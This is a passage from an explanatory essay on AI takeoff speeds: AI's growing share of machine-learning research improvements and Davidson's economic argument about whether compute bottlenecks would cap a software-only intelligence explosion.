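| Changes to how GPT-5.6 generates text | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15% more output for the same resources | 5 |
| A faster way of multiplying matrices in Google's Gemini | AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system | 1% less training time | 69 |
| A small change to Stockfish | A language model | 0.6% more speed | 116 |

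AlphaEvolve made one calculation 23% faster, but that calculation took up only a small part of Gemini's training.

Muon appeared in the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which anyone can try to train a small language model to a fixed standard in less time. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* uses the contest's public record as a case study and counts Muon, which cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, among the deep contributions. The training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, or between nine and ten doublings, and even a deep contribution like Muon was worth only a third of a doubling. By August 2026, AI had contributed five of the improvements, which made up a fairly small share of the total. The AI researcher Jerry Tworek joked that "we have at least a few nights of good sleep ahead," given how little so much AI effort had produced.

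AI may be better at refining existing approaches than at finding new ones. In January 2026, an AI method called TTT-Discover improved a piece of code used by AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its version outperformed the best human one by more than 15%. The engineers who set the task said its strategy was "similar to the current best humans, but executed better."

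If progress continues one patch at a time, Hanson is right about the size of the steps. A takeoff would still be possible if AI found the patches quickly enough, and some experiments suggest it might. For example, Kirgis and colleagues mention a large automated search on the nanoGPT task that started from the human record and, according to its developers, beat it.

Patches to the training method also take effect only when the next model is trained. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* therefore revised its model of AI progress to include the training needed to apply software improvements, which lowered its estimate of the chance of a very fast takeoff.

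### Whether experiments would hold AI back

Even if AI becomes as good at AI research as it is at mathematics, it would still need computation to test its ideas, and the stock of chips is fixed in a takeoff driven by software alone. As the easy ideas run out, each new one may take more experiments to find. Once researchers have made the experiments as efficient as they can, further cleverness may not help much.

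Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calls this the best objection to such a takeoff. He examines a version of it that Epoch AI had put forward, which uses a standard formula from economics. In its simplest form, the speed of progress is

(½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where K is computation and L is research labour, both set to 1 at today's levels. The number ρ (rho) measures how well one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, each needs the other. As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero, and the speed approaches 2 raised to the power 1/|ρ|. If ρ is −0.2, progress can never go more than 32 times as fast as today, however many brilliant AIs do the research.

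| Research labour compared with today | Speed if ρ = 0 | Speed if ρ = −0.2 | Speed if ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 | 5.7 |

Epoch AI used −0.4, based on a study of American manufacturing, and argued that a software explosion would then end before efficiency had risen tenfold, which is about 3.3 doublings.

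Davidson thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. Economists have usually estimated it where the ratio of labour to equipment varied by a factor of about two, while a takeoff would change that ratio by a factor of many thousands. They also measured the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers gave a median estimate that progress would be six times faster if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its typical one. Firms also reorganise their work over long periods to make better use of whatever they have most of, and AI might do this in days or weeks.

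These are good reasons to distrust a figure from manufacturing, but they don't establish a better one. Davidson says the difference between 0 and −0.2 hardly matters early in an explosion. But once labour has grown a thousandfold, the table shows progress three times slower at −0.2 than at 0.

A reader of his essay pointed out a problem with the formula. In a world with today's computers but only one AI researcher, who thought ten times more slowly than usual, setting both K and L to 1 would imply that no number of geniuses could make progress more than a few times faster. Yet our own AI companies obviously outpace that one person by much more. The ceiling therefore depends on the current balance between labour and computation. At ρ = −0.2, if companies already have ten times as much labour as would match their computation, more labour can speed up progress by at most about 12 times, rather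 than 32. If they have only a tenth as much, the limit is about 115 times.

Davidson's most important reply is that research needs experiments, and computation matters only for running them. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The number of experiments researchers can run therefore grows as the AI improves, even without more chips.

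One objection is that only large experiments show what will work in the largest models, and better software doesn't allow more of them on the same chips. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from small experiments. He adds that the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs has fallen over the past decade, because those runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips. If such experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed.

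Evidence that some improvements depend on scale weakens both answers. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM appears to grow so quickly with scale that an experiment with a hundredth of the computation would show only about a sixth of it. Another idea that scaled the same way could make the largest runs four times as efficient and still look worse than the existing method in the small experiment. Researchers could test it at several small sizes and extend the trend, but an OpenAI team that used this approach got the wrong recipe for dividing computation between model size and data. Large experiments also became scarcer relative to the largest runs, but those runs kept growing, which produced further gains from ideas that researchers already had. A takeoff on a fixed stock of chips wouldn't have that help.

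Davidson also argues that a bottleneck would prevent a takeoff only if it blocked every route to better AI. AI might design more informative experiments, stop unpromising ones early, produce better training data, or improve the software around a model without retraining it. Many of these are patches, and some need very little computation.

He very tentatively gives a 10% to 40% chance that, within a year and without new hardware, software will raise effective training compute by at least five orders of magnitude. Five orders of magnitude is about 17 doublings, or one every three weeks. Forethought estimates the same gap between its imagined GPT-6 and the human brain, so a takeoff that fast wouldn't need the more speculative gains beyond the brain.
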